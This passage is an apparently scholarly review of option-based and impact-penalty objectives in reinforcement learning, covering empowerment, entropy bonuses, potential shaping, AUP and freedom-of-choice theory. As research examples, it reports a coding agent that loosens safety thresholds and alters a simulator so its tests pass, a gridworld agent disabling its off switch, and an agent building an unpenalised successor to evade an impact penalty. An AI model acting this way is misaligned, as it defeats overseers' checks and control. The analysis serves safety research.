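A robot that maximises empowerment also never delivers its parcel. In the three-state example, its one-step empowerment is about 0.005 bits while it waits, because trying to get a parcel rarely changes anything. Its empowerment is 1 bit while it holds a parcel, because it can either keep or deliver the parcel, and 0 bits at delivery, because every action leads back to waiting. These scores meet both conditions for holding the parcel forever, so the robot's true average is −1.

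This follows from the two conditions, which apply to any objective that gives each state a fixed score, and not from Marklund and colleagues' theorem about conflation. In this example, a conflating proxy always scores delivery highest, because delivery has both the highest reward and the highest value, but empowerment scores it lowest. In general, option-based objectives reward usefulness for many possible goals, while conflation rewards usefulness for the intended one. The theorem therefore applies to option-based objectives only by analogy, unless someone checks that its conditions hold.

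The result also depends on the environment. Suppose the robot has to deliver a parcel as soon as it picks one up. Holding a parcel then has an empowerment of 0 bits, so the robot prefers to keep waiting. It still delivers nothing, but it does no harm and averages 0 instead of −1.

The problem would remain even if the score were based on the right goal. If POWER were calculated for delivery alone, there would be nothing to average over, and each state's score would depend on its value minus its present reward. In the table, that difference is 0 for waiting, 19.63 for holding a parcel and −0.19 for delivering it. A robot that maximised this score would hold the parcel forever, because it would be rewarded for being able to deliver and not for delivering.

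### Outcome-based objectives can also fail

Designers can avoid rewarding the means by rewarding outcomes directly, but they may still describe those outcomes badly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a very capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy for what its designers want. In one example, a coding agent manages an energy grid and earns reward for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This could cause a catastrophic blackout.

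They compare an agent that knows nothing about the world or its designers' wishes with one that understands the world and skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal. The first is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over, while the second could do far more damage. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† set between the performance levels of these two agents.

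Their main theorem gives the least information about the designers' wishes that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ v)

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The number v is the average true reward from pursuing the best arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. D measures how different two coins are if they land heads with probabilities V† and v. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the designers might need to list millions or billions of outcomes in case some prove impossible. Their conclusion that the amount of information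 required is prohibitive therefore depends on these estimates as well as on the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, although similar outcomes usually have similar value. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the minimum could remain very large if all the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

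They also prove that, under a mild condition, a limited agent can improve on harmless ignorance even with a proxy that has very little information, if it optimises the proxy gently enough and stays close to its starting behaviour. Another remedy is to keep updating the objective as people see what the agent does, since the theorem covers only objectives that designers fix in advance.

The theorem assumes a proxy that doesn't depend on how the environment works, so it doesn't cover empowerment. Still, rewarding options instead of outcomes adds no information about what the designers want.

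A failure to achieve the intended goal may also be fairly mild. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes measuring harm from a baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below the baseline is harmful, but the harm may be no worse than a broken vase. To measure its severity, the paper adds a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In a game where people have built a city, this might be the value of a random jumble of blocks. An agent that lowers the value halfway from the baseline to this point has a degree of catastrophe of 0.5.

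By this standard, the agent that collected too many keys did no harm if nobody else would have opened the chests, because it still opened some. The robot that never puts down its parcel does harm, because it averages −1, while its designers would get 0 by leaving it switched off.

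## Adding an option term to a task reward

An agent that maximises only its options has no reason to deliver a parcel, so designers usually combine an option term with a task reward:

total = task reward + λ × option score

The option term may help the agent explore during training, recover from surprises or adapt to a new goal. The weight λ sets how much task reward the agent will give up for a larger option term. A larger reward for delivery can now change the agent's behaviour, but whether the agent finishes its task also depends on λ and how far ahead it looks.

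### A courier with an entropy bonus

Suppose a courier robot is carrying a parcel through a building where all the rooms are equivalent. At each step it can take one of five actions. Four lead to other rooms. The fifth delivers the parcel, gives a reward of R and ends the episode, which is a single run of the task. The designers add a bonus of λ times the entropy of the robot's choice of action, measured in nats.

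A robot that delivers at once earns R. A robot that never delivers, and chooses evenly among the four moves, earns λ ln 4 at every step. Its discounted total is

λ ln 4 + γλ ln 4 + γ²λ ln 4 + … = λ ln 4 / (1 − γ)

which is 13.9λ at γ = 0.9 and 138.6λ at γ = 0.99. If R = 20 and λ = 1, delivering at once is better at γ = 0.9 but far worse at γ = 0.99.

Raising γ, which makes the robot more farsighted, worsens the conflict. The robot receives the delivery reward once, but it receives the bonus for as long as it keeps going, so a higher γ increases the total value of the bonus and leaves the value of an immediate delivery unchanged. If each delivery led to a new parcel instead of ending the episode, the robot could deliver without losing its later bonuses.

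This calculation compares only two policies, and neither is the best one. The best policy gives every action some probability, and its value V satisfies

V = λ ln[4 exp(γV/λ) + exp(R/λ)]

At each step, the robot delivers with probability exp[(R − V)/λ]. With R = 20 and λ = 1, that probability is about one half at γ = 0.9, so the robot usually delivers within a few steps. At γ = 0.99, the probability is less than one in 10⁵¹.

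The designers could set R above the largest total the bonus could reach, if they knew that total. A blog post, *Goal Hijacking*, also suggests bonuses that run out, such as a reward that shrinks each time the agent visits the same state. That works for curiosity, but a bonus for having options wouldn't run out this way, because visiting a room doesn't reduce its number of exits.

### Entropy bonuses in robot control

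Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains agents on this kind of combined objective. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, adds the entropy of the agent's actions to its task reward. Designers mostly include the entropy term to improve exploration and make behaviour more robust, not to make the agent value options, but the agent still learns from the combined total.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, found the courier's problem in trained agents. SAC gives the bonus during an episode but not after it ends, an effect they call reward inflation. In their simplest test, the agent moved along a chain of five positions and lost 0.05 per step until it reached the far end, which ended the episode. With λ = 0.2, acting at random earned a bonus of about 0.14 per step, a net gain of about 0.09. When λ stayed fixed, the agent made hardly any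 progress towards the far end.

In another test, a two-legged robot could earn 300 by walking to a distant point and would lose 100 if it fell. Partway through training, it learned to do the splits and stay there, collecting entropy bonuses until the time limit. With continuous actions, entropy can also be negative, which turns the bonus into a penalty and may lead the agent to end its episode too early.

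An entropy bonus can mislead an agent even when it can't prolong the episode. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two decisions. The agent's first action leads to either a good state or a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the range of possible actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The agent should enter the good state and choose one of the rewarded actions. But with the entropy bonus included (λ = 1, γ = 0.99), choosing the good state has a value of −0.60 and choosing the bad state has a value of −0.30, because in the bad state the agent can act completely at random without lowering its reward. SAC learned to choose the bad state, while PPO, run without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good one.

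The bad state allows high action entropy, but every action there has the same result, so its empowerment is 0 bits, compared with 1 bit in the good state. An empowerment bonus would therefore have favoured the good state in this example, though it would still discourage the courier from ending its episode.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that in any environment with continuous actions, adding certain states would leave the best policy for the task unchanged but make the best policy for the combined objective do as badly at the task as the worst policy. More training wouldn't help an agent that had already found the best policy for the combined objective. The theorem doesn't establish how often such states occur naturally, so the experiments matter more for designers. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It had learned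 to fly the quadrotor under simplified physics, but always failed under a realistic model that required more precise control.

SAC did better than PPO in three other environments. In one, the agent had to go around a wall to reach its goal. The PPO agent got stuck in front of the wall, close to the goal, while the SAC agent kept trying other actions and found a way past.

### Entropy bonuses in language models

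When researchers train a language model by reinforcement learning, each action is a token (a word or part of a word). The model's choices can become predictable before it has found good solutions. An entropy bonus is the standard remedy, but its weight is hard to set.

*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a weight of 0.005 made a mathematics model's entropy explode by step 40, while 0.001 did not. The right weight also depends on response length. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, *TRE* (2026) found that a weight of 0.01 lowered performance by 30% even at 32 tokens. A weight of 0.0001 helped at 32 tokens but not at 512.

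Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, offers a partial explanation. He proves an upper limit on how far a trained model can fall short of the best reward, and the bonus adds this term to it:

λH ln(|A| / |A*|^(1/H))

H is the length of the response, |A| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and |A*| is the number of best possible responses. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a response of 1,000 tokens and a single best response, the term is about 11,900λ. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the limit gives a guarantee only if λ is below about 0.00008. An upper limit doesn't show that the harm will occur, but Shen found a similar pattern in a small test with 100,000 actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were best, but not when five or fewer were.

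Most tokens in a model's vocabulary make no sense at any given point in a response. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, report that in one model, on average, fewer than five of 152,064 tokens had a probability above one in a million. An entropy bonus pushes probability towards these unlikely tokens at every step. A single odd token can damage the rest of the response, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. In their test with an entropy bonus weight of 0.05, the model's choices became nearly uniform.

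Both papers propose a more selective bonus. Shen counts entropy only among the more likely tokens, and adjusts the bonus's weight when entropy leaves a chosen range. Hu and colleagues add a random number to half of the training prompts. They reward the model for varied responses to prompts without a number and predictable responses to prompts with one. This is close to maximising the mutual information between the number and the response, so it resembles empowerment more than path entropy. On four models, their method raised the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 0.2 to 4.0 percentage points over training with no bonus.

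It isn't clear that language models need an entropy bonus. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have achieved strong results both with and without one. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy did not reliably predict performance on most benchmarks.

### Shrinking or changing the bonus

Designers can reduce λ during training so the agent explores early and focuses on the task later. In the courier example with R = 20 and γ = 0.99, delivering at once beats roaming forever when λ is below 0.14.

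Shrinking λ to zero doesn't always recover the best policy. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that are penalized for departing from a reference policy. With a discrete set of actions, the agent's value approaches the best possible as λ shrinks, if the reference policy gives every action some probability. With continuous actions, this can fail. Suppose an agent can choose any number between 0 and 1, and only exactly 1/2 earns a reward. If the reference policy chooses uniformly across the range, it picks exactly 1/2 with probability zero, and the agent's value stays at zero however small λ becomes.

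The agent also learns while λ is still large. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the walking robot kept doing the splits long after its bonus had become very small. They warn that by the time the bonus has faded, the agent explores so little that it may stay stuck in a poor habit.

Two modified versions of SAC solved the chain task. The first used entropy when adjusting its present choices but left it out of its estimates of future value, so prolonging an episode earned no extra bonus. The second subtracted the bonus's running average. Across a wide range of simulated control tasks, the first version generally matched or outperformed the original SAC.

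Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, instead set a budget for the entropy of the whole run and estimate future reward and future entropy separately. In the courier example with γ = 0.9, a budget of 2 nats would rule out roaming evenly forever, which uses 13.9 nats. A simulated humanoid robot got an average return of 12,542 with their method, compared with 10,829 with the algorithm they extended. They still had to choose the budget by hand, and made it smaller for two robots that tended to fall when they acted too randomly.

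Another remedy is to measure entropy relative to a default policy. Suppose the courier's default is to choose all five actions equally often, and its penalty is λ times the relative entropy between its own choices and the default. The penalty for delivering at once is λ ln 5, or 1.6λ. The penalty for roaming evenly among the four rooms is λ ln(5/4) at every step, which adds up to 2.2λ at γ = 0.9 and 22λ at γ = 0.99. Delivering is now better at both values for any positive R, and its advantage grows with γ. But as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues showed, this kind of relative entropy gives an agent no preference for states with many actions, so the designers resolve the conflict by giving up the option-seeking part of the bonus.

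### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus never changes which policies are best. The designers give every state a potential Φ(s), which could be its empowerment, and reward the agent for changes in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

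In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. If the designers set the potential of every end state to zero, a run that ends leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect. A run that never ends also leaves only −Φ(s₀) if the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks to zero as T grows.

Suppose each room in the courier's building has a potential of 2, the delivered state has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. If the robot delivers at once, it loses 2 in potential and earns R. If it roams forever, its reward is 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 per step, which also adds up to −2 after discounting. The robot therefore delivers for any positive R.

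Because of this guarantee, the bonus can't make the best policy keep a spare route open at the expense of the task, though it may help the agent learn faster, for example by drawing it away from dead ends. The guarantee depends on the potential being zero at the end. If the designers gave one kind of ending a higher potential than another, the agent could have a reason to prefer that ending.

The cancellation can break when Φ changes during learning, as it would if Φ were a neural network's estimate of empowerment. Let Φₜ be the estimate in use at step t. If the designers use Φₜ for both states in that step, the terms for state sₜ leave a remainder of

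γᵗ[Φₜ₋₁(sₜ) − Φₜ(sₜ)]

If the estimate for a room falls from 3 to 2 while the robot is there, the robot gains 1, before discounting. It could therefore profit from visiting states whose estimates are about to fall. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the sum telescopes again if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ)

An agent that learns from stored experience must then store those potentials too. Even so, the guarantee covers only the best policies, and changing bonuses may still affect what an agent learns in limited training.

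### Goal-directed empowerment

Designers who want the finished agent to keep options open have to accept some loss of task reward. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, measure this trade by calculating empowerment under a limit on how much the options may cost:

max I(Aʰ; S | s), subject to E[Q(s, Aʰ)] ≥ Q̄

Aʰ is a sequence of h actions and S is the state it leads to. Q is the expected return from carrying out the sequence and then acting optimally for the task, and Q̄ is the lowest average return the designers will accept. A version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that also multiplies each sequence's probability by exp(μQ) finds the maximum. With μ = 0, the result is ordinary empowerment. As μ grows, sequences that are bad for the task get less weight.

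A state far from the goal may still score highly because it offers several acceptable routes. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore choose actions with a separate rule that combines the immediate reward, the return weighted by μ, and the information term. They tested it on small grids where every step gave a reward of −1 until the agent reached its goal.

In one grid, the shortest route to the goal went through a narrow tunnel. With μ = 0.03, the agent stopped at the tunnel's entrance. With μ = 0.04, it stopped one cell inside, and with μ = 0.17, it went through to the goal. The weight therefore matters as much here as it did for the courier. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that stopping could make sense if the agent might receive a different goal later.

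They tested this idea by moving the goal to a random place five to eight steps into a run. One agent had set off along the shortest route, through a tunnel, and the other along a longer, more open one. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent on the open route did no worse after the change, and perhaps slightly better. The comparison left out what each agent had earned before the change, so it doesn't show that the open route was worth taking overall.

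### Penalising changes in what is attainable

Designers can also measure what an agent could attain and penalise it for changing that, rather than reward it for gaining options. The aim is to prevent side effects, such as broken vases, without listing everything the agent must not break.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, which is how things would be if the agent had done nothing:

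penalty = (1/N) Σ max[ρ(s′, x) − ρ(s, x), 0]

The sum covers all N possible states x. The number ρ(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already at x, falls as x takes more steps to reach, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. If we ignore the number of steps and breaking a vase puts 30 of 100 states out of reach, the penalty is 0.3. States that become easier to reach don't reduce the penalty.

Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) in 2019. AUP compares how well the agent could pursue a set of n auxiliary goals. In one form, the agent's reward is

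R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the best expected return on auxiliary goal i after the given action. Suppose a short route breaks a vase, and a detour reduces the task reward by 2 because it takes extra steps. Breaking the vase lowers the best expected return on one of the two auxiliary goals from 10 to 0 and doesn't affect the other. The penalty for the short route is 10λ/2 = 5λ, so the robot takes the detour if λ is above 0.4.

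In the early experiments, the auxiliary goals were random reward functions. Turner said on the AXRP podcast that he hoped an agent that preserved its ability to pursue many random goals would also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody had specified it. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages the agent from gathering power that its task doesn't require.

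These penalties can also discourage delivery, because delivering a parcel closes off other uses for it. But the courier incurs the penalty for delivering only once. Relative reachability is never more than 1, so if its weight were λ and moving between rooms carried no penalty, the courier would deliver whenever R was greater than λ, at any discount factor.

### Tests and loopholes

Both methods did well in small gridworlds. In one, agents with either penalty took a slightly longer path rather than push a box into a corner, where it would be stuck. In another, an ordinary agent disabled its off switch so that it could finish its task. An AUP agent left the switch alone, because staying on would have greatly increased what it could attain and so incurred a penalty.

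In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and interact, so a small disturbance can spread. AUP reduced side effects, and Turner told the AXRP podcast that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough. The AUP agent sometimes earned more task reward than an agent trained on that reward alone.

The choice of baseline creates several loopholes. If designers compare the present with the starting state, the agent may try to prevent changes it didn't cause, such as sushi reaching the end of a conveyor belt. If they compare the present with a world where the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

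AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, but this creates another. Suppose an agent opens a door on its way out, and wind will wreck the room unless the agent shuts it again. Once the door is open, the baseline of doing nothing includes the damage. Shutting the door would change what is attainable, so the agent has a reason to leave it open. Turner told AXRP that he didn't know how to fix this while keeping the benefits of the baseline. Some environments also have no safe way to do nothing, for example when an agent must keep moving and every move closes off some options.

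Stuart Armstrong identified a different loophole in AUP. An agent could build a second agent that has no penalty, then restrict its own abilities so that its attainable returns hardly change. The second agent could then do what the penalty was meant to prevent. AUP can miss a loss of options that affects only people, because it measures what the agent itself can attain. It does this partly because the agent's actions are easier to specify than a person's.

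In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a variant that rewards an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. To discourage interference, it counts only tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing.

These successes came from gridworlds and games, and the penalties are still research proposals. In 2021 Turner still thought they could help stop robots from breaking things, but he had become less hopeful about using them to make very capable AI safe. Even if designers could reliably set how much impact an AI could have, he expected competition to push some of them to set it too high. He also noted that including a penalty in the training objective doesn't ensure that the trained agent will adopt that objective.

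## Which options should count

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Suppose a state records whether a vase is intact and whether each of 20 specks of dust is on the floor. Breaking the vase makes half of the states unreachable. Permanently removing the dust makes more than 99.9999% of them unreachable, so a cleaning robot's penalty for doing its job is almost twice its penalty for breaking the vase. Designers can avoid this by leaving dust out of the state description, but that requires them to decide that dust doesn't matter.

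Every option-based objective depends on decisions about which options count. Economists and philosophers face these decisions too when they ask how much freedom a set of options, which they call a menu, gives a person who will pick one of them.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus by the freedom they offer:

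- *Anonymity*: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity*: two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option they share, doesn't change how they rank.

They proved that counting the options is the only ranking that satisfies all three. For example, compare {tea, coffee} with {water, juice}. By anonymity, tea alone offers as much freedom as water alone, so adding coffee to both makes {tea, coffee} equal to {water, coffee}. Coffee alone also equals juice alone, so adding water to both makes {water, coffee} equal to {water, juice}. Therefore {tea, coffee} equals {water, juice}. Strict monotonicity ranks {tea, coffee} above tea alone, and adding milk to both ranks {tea, coffee, milk} above {tea, milk}. Repeating these steps shows that any longer menu ranks above any shorter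 one.

When every action has one certain result, empowerment also ranks situations by counting. A designer who uses it therefore accepts all three axioms, at least for the results the agent can sense.

Foster (2010) relaxed the axioms one at a time in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* and found that the counting result depends mostly on anonymity. If adding a second option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If independence also covers only adding options and not removing them, the count may stop at some maximum, so that, for example, all menus with five or more options tie. The quality of the options still makes no difference in any of these rankings.

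Anonymity means that someone whose only option is a job they love has no more freedom than someone whose only option is a job they hate. Foster thinks counting is reasonable if we have no way to tell the options apart. But we usually know something about what people prefer, and he argues that supporters of anonymity must then explain why we should ignore that knowledge.

The economist Amartya Sen held that the extent of a person's freedom depends on the value of the options available, as Costella explains in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (2023). Sen objected to the kind of conclusion that follows from simply counting options, such as that three dreadful jobs offer as much freedom as three excellent ones.

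A count also depends on how finely we divide the options. If a commuter can already take a train, adding a bus route doubles the count. If the route has red and blue buses and we list them separately, adding it triples the count.

### Uncertain tastes

Economists have traditionally valued a menu only by its best option. Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that, under standard theory, a person who lost every option except the best one would be exactly as well off as before.

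Other options can matter if people don't yet know which one they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who never prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it, and who may prefer two menus combined to either one alone. He showed how to represent their choices as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. In a simple form, the value of a menu M is

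V(M) = Σ p(t) × max u(x, t)

Here p(t) is the probability that the person's tastes will turn out to be t, u(x, t) is how much they would then value option x, and the maximum covers every option in M.

Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who may turn out to prefer either civil engineering or teaching. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she will prefer engineering, and that the job she prefers will be worth 10 to her and the other job will be worth 4. A menu with only engineering is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and one with only teaching is worth 6.4. A menu with both is worth 10, because she can wait and choose the one she prefers. Adding a third job that would be worth 2 to her in either case leaves the value at 10, although it raises the number of options from two to three.

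POWER has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes. In both cases, someone has to specify which goals are possible and how likely each one is. Counting options is the special case in which that person has no information about which goals are more likely. Foster notes that if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, averaging over the rankings can give Pattanaik and Xu's count. For example, if the value of each option is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, which depends only on the number of options.

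Adding options can hurt a person, even when the options are relevant. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves by limiting their options. Someone trying to give up sugar might choose a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert, because they expect to be tempted. An assistant that added dessert to their menu would give them more options but make them worse off.

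### Options that a person can refuse

In Kreps's theory, options have value only because people might later choose them. Sen argues that an option can matter even if the person would never choose it. Someone who fasts and someone who has no food both go hungry, but only the first could have eaten. If the fasting person's food disappears, they can no longer fast, so they lose something even though they did not intend to eat.

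The philosopher Ian Carter defends the more general claim that freedom has value independent of the particular options it contains. Costella describes one argument for this view, that having options lets people reject the ones they don't want. Carter and others treat this ability as a precondition for agency.

This is a reason to care about people's options even when we don't know their goals. But we can't use it to compare two sets of options, since a person can refuse a dreadful job as easily as an excellent one. It also gives designers no reason to value a delivery robot's options for their own sake, unless they think the robot's agency matters too.

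*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* challenges the idea that freedom of choice is valuable in itself. It lists five conditions that should hold if the idea is right. For example, a menu with one option should offer no valuable freedom of choice, and adding an option should never reduce the value. Adding an option that every rational person must rank below those already available should not increase the value, but it would if the value were measured by simply counting options. The paper uses a counterexample to argue that the five conditions can't all be true.

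### From attaining goals to having influence

Empowerment measures influence without asking what anyone wants. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig examine how this influence relates to a person's ability to achieve their goals. They imagine a person who has one of N candidate goals and a robot that doesn't know which. They compare three quantities:

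- *Attainment* is how likely the person would be to achieve each candidate goal if they pursued it. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power combines these probabilities into one score.
- *Goal revelation* is the number of bits that an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens.
- *Empowerment* is the most information that the person's actions could carry into the whole course of events, rather than only the final state.

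Their main theorem puts these in order:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E

G is the person's goal, ξ is the course of events and A is the person's sequence of actions. I(G; ξ) is goal revelation and E is empowerment. I(A → ξ) is the information the person's actual behaviour carries into later events, where each action may respond to what has happened so far. B is a minimum that depends on attainment.

The right-hand inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over every way the person could behave, including how they actually behave. The middle one holds because the person's goal can affect events only through their actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions do.

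The inequality on the left depends on a guessing argument. If people usually achieve what they pursue, an observer can guess that the goal they achieved is the one they wanted. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the success rate of these guesses into bits. Suppose all N goals are equally likely, no course of events satisfies two of them, and people fail to attain their goals with an average probability of e. In its simplest form, the minimum is then

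B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. (If the person does no better than chance, B is zero.) With four goals and no failures, B is 2 bits, the most that anyone could learn about which of four equally likely goals the person has. With a 10% failure rate, it is about 1.37 bits.

High attainment therefore guarantees some revelation and some empowerment, but neither one alone guarantees high attainment. A person can have a lot of influence while events reveal nothing about their goal, and events can reveal the goal without the person achieving it.

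### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example to show that empowerment doesn't guarantee revelation. A person is in a hub with a board of switches and doors to several rooms, and wants to enter one particular room. The robot can make either the switches or the doors work, but not both.

Suppose there are four rooms and seven switches, and the person has three steps. If the switches work, at each step the person can flip one of the seven or wait. These eight choices allow 8³ = 512 different sequences of events, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. But the person can't enter any of the rooms, so every goal is unattainable. If they keep trying the door they want, the same events follow whichever door it is, so revelation is zero.

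If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one. There are then 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible courses of events, so empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. The person can now attain any of the four goals with certainty, and revelation is 2 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment still chooses the switches, because they give 5.30 bits more empowerment than the doors.

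The problem remains if we count only the final states, as in the original definition of empowerment, instead of whole courses of events. The person can leave the board in 64 different arrangements, which gives 6 bits. With the doors working, the person can end in any of the four rooms or the hub, which gives only 2.32 bits.

Adding switches widens the gap. With 100 switches, the board scores about 20 bits and still does nothing for the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board scores higher whenever the switches outnumber the goals, and that the gap can grow without limit. They think realistic environments have a similar imbalance, because human goals are few and coarse compared with everything that could vary. For example, we care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust is.

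### The scrambled interface

Revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. Suppose a person has one of two goals, and the interface gives them what they ask for 90% of the time. Otherwise it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal in nine cases out of ten, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now suppose someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal produces the other one. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted 90% of the time, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person's chance of achieving either goal falls from 90% to zero, and the guaranteed minimum B falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

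Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that a measure can't guarantee attainment if it ignores which goal goes with which result. Swapping which action leads to which result doesn't change empowerment either. They cite a similar observation by Siddharth Reddy and colleagues in 2022, that randomly rearranging a keyboard doesn't change the information between the user's commands and the next state.

The example assumes that the person keeps pursuing each goal in the same way after the swap. Someone who noticed the swap could ask for the opposite of what they wanted and again succeed 90% of the time. The problem is therefore more serious when the interface has many controls, or when the person gets few chances to learn them.

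Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a second minimum for revelation, which designers could estimate from records of people using a system. It depends on how often people achieve the goal they pursue, compared with how often the same events would satisfy a goal picked at random. Suppose every session satisfies exactly one of four goals, and it is the one the person wanted 80% of the time. A goal picked at random would be satisfied 25% of the time, so the minimum is 0.96 bits. But if the system never gave people what they wanted, the minimum would still be 0.42 bits, because each session would rule out one goal. Designers who monitored this figure would therefore also have to check the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on the figure, because the system could then learn to distort the measurement.

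### How often the measures agree

The board and the swapped connections are deliberately extreme examples. To test more ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Any of these outcomes could be the person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve it.

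The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the guaranteed minimum 0.274 bits. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, compared with the 2% we would expect by chance. Revelation and the guaranteed minimum agreed in 41.8%. Many of the disagreements were small. On average, the state with the highest revelation had higher empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment.

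Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that their simulations favour agreement. Every outcome was something the person might want, so there were no useless switches, and no interface was designed to deliver the wrong goal. They expect that adding either problem could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. Agreement also fell as the environments grew. The rank correlation between empowerment and revelation dropped from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

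### From a person's goals to a designer's

These results concern a robot that controls a person's options. Applying them to an agent that maximises its own empowerment is an inference, and only part of the argument carries over.

Suppose the parcel robot can enter either a lobby with doors to four delivery rooms or a cupboard with seven light switches and no other exit. If it can take three steps after entering, the same arithmetic gives an empowerment of 3.70 bits for the lobby and 9 bits for the cupboard. The robot prefers the cupboard, whichever room its designers want the parcel to reach. This conclusion depends only on the two scores, so it holds even though the goal belongs to the designers and not to the robot.

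The link between attainment and revelation is different because it depends on someone pursuing the goal. The robot's empowerment is high in the lobby, where it could make any of the four deliveries. But its behaviour doesn't depend on which delivery its designers want, so watching it reveals nothing about their goal.

If the robot couldn't sense the switches, the cupboard would score 0 bits and the robot would prefer the lobby. Designers decide which options count when they choose the agent's sensors, as with Klyubin and colleagues' pushable box.

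### Influence and randomness that teach nothing

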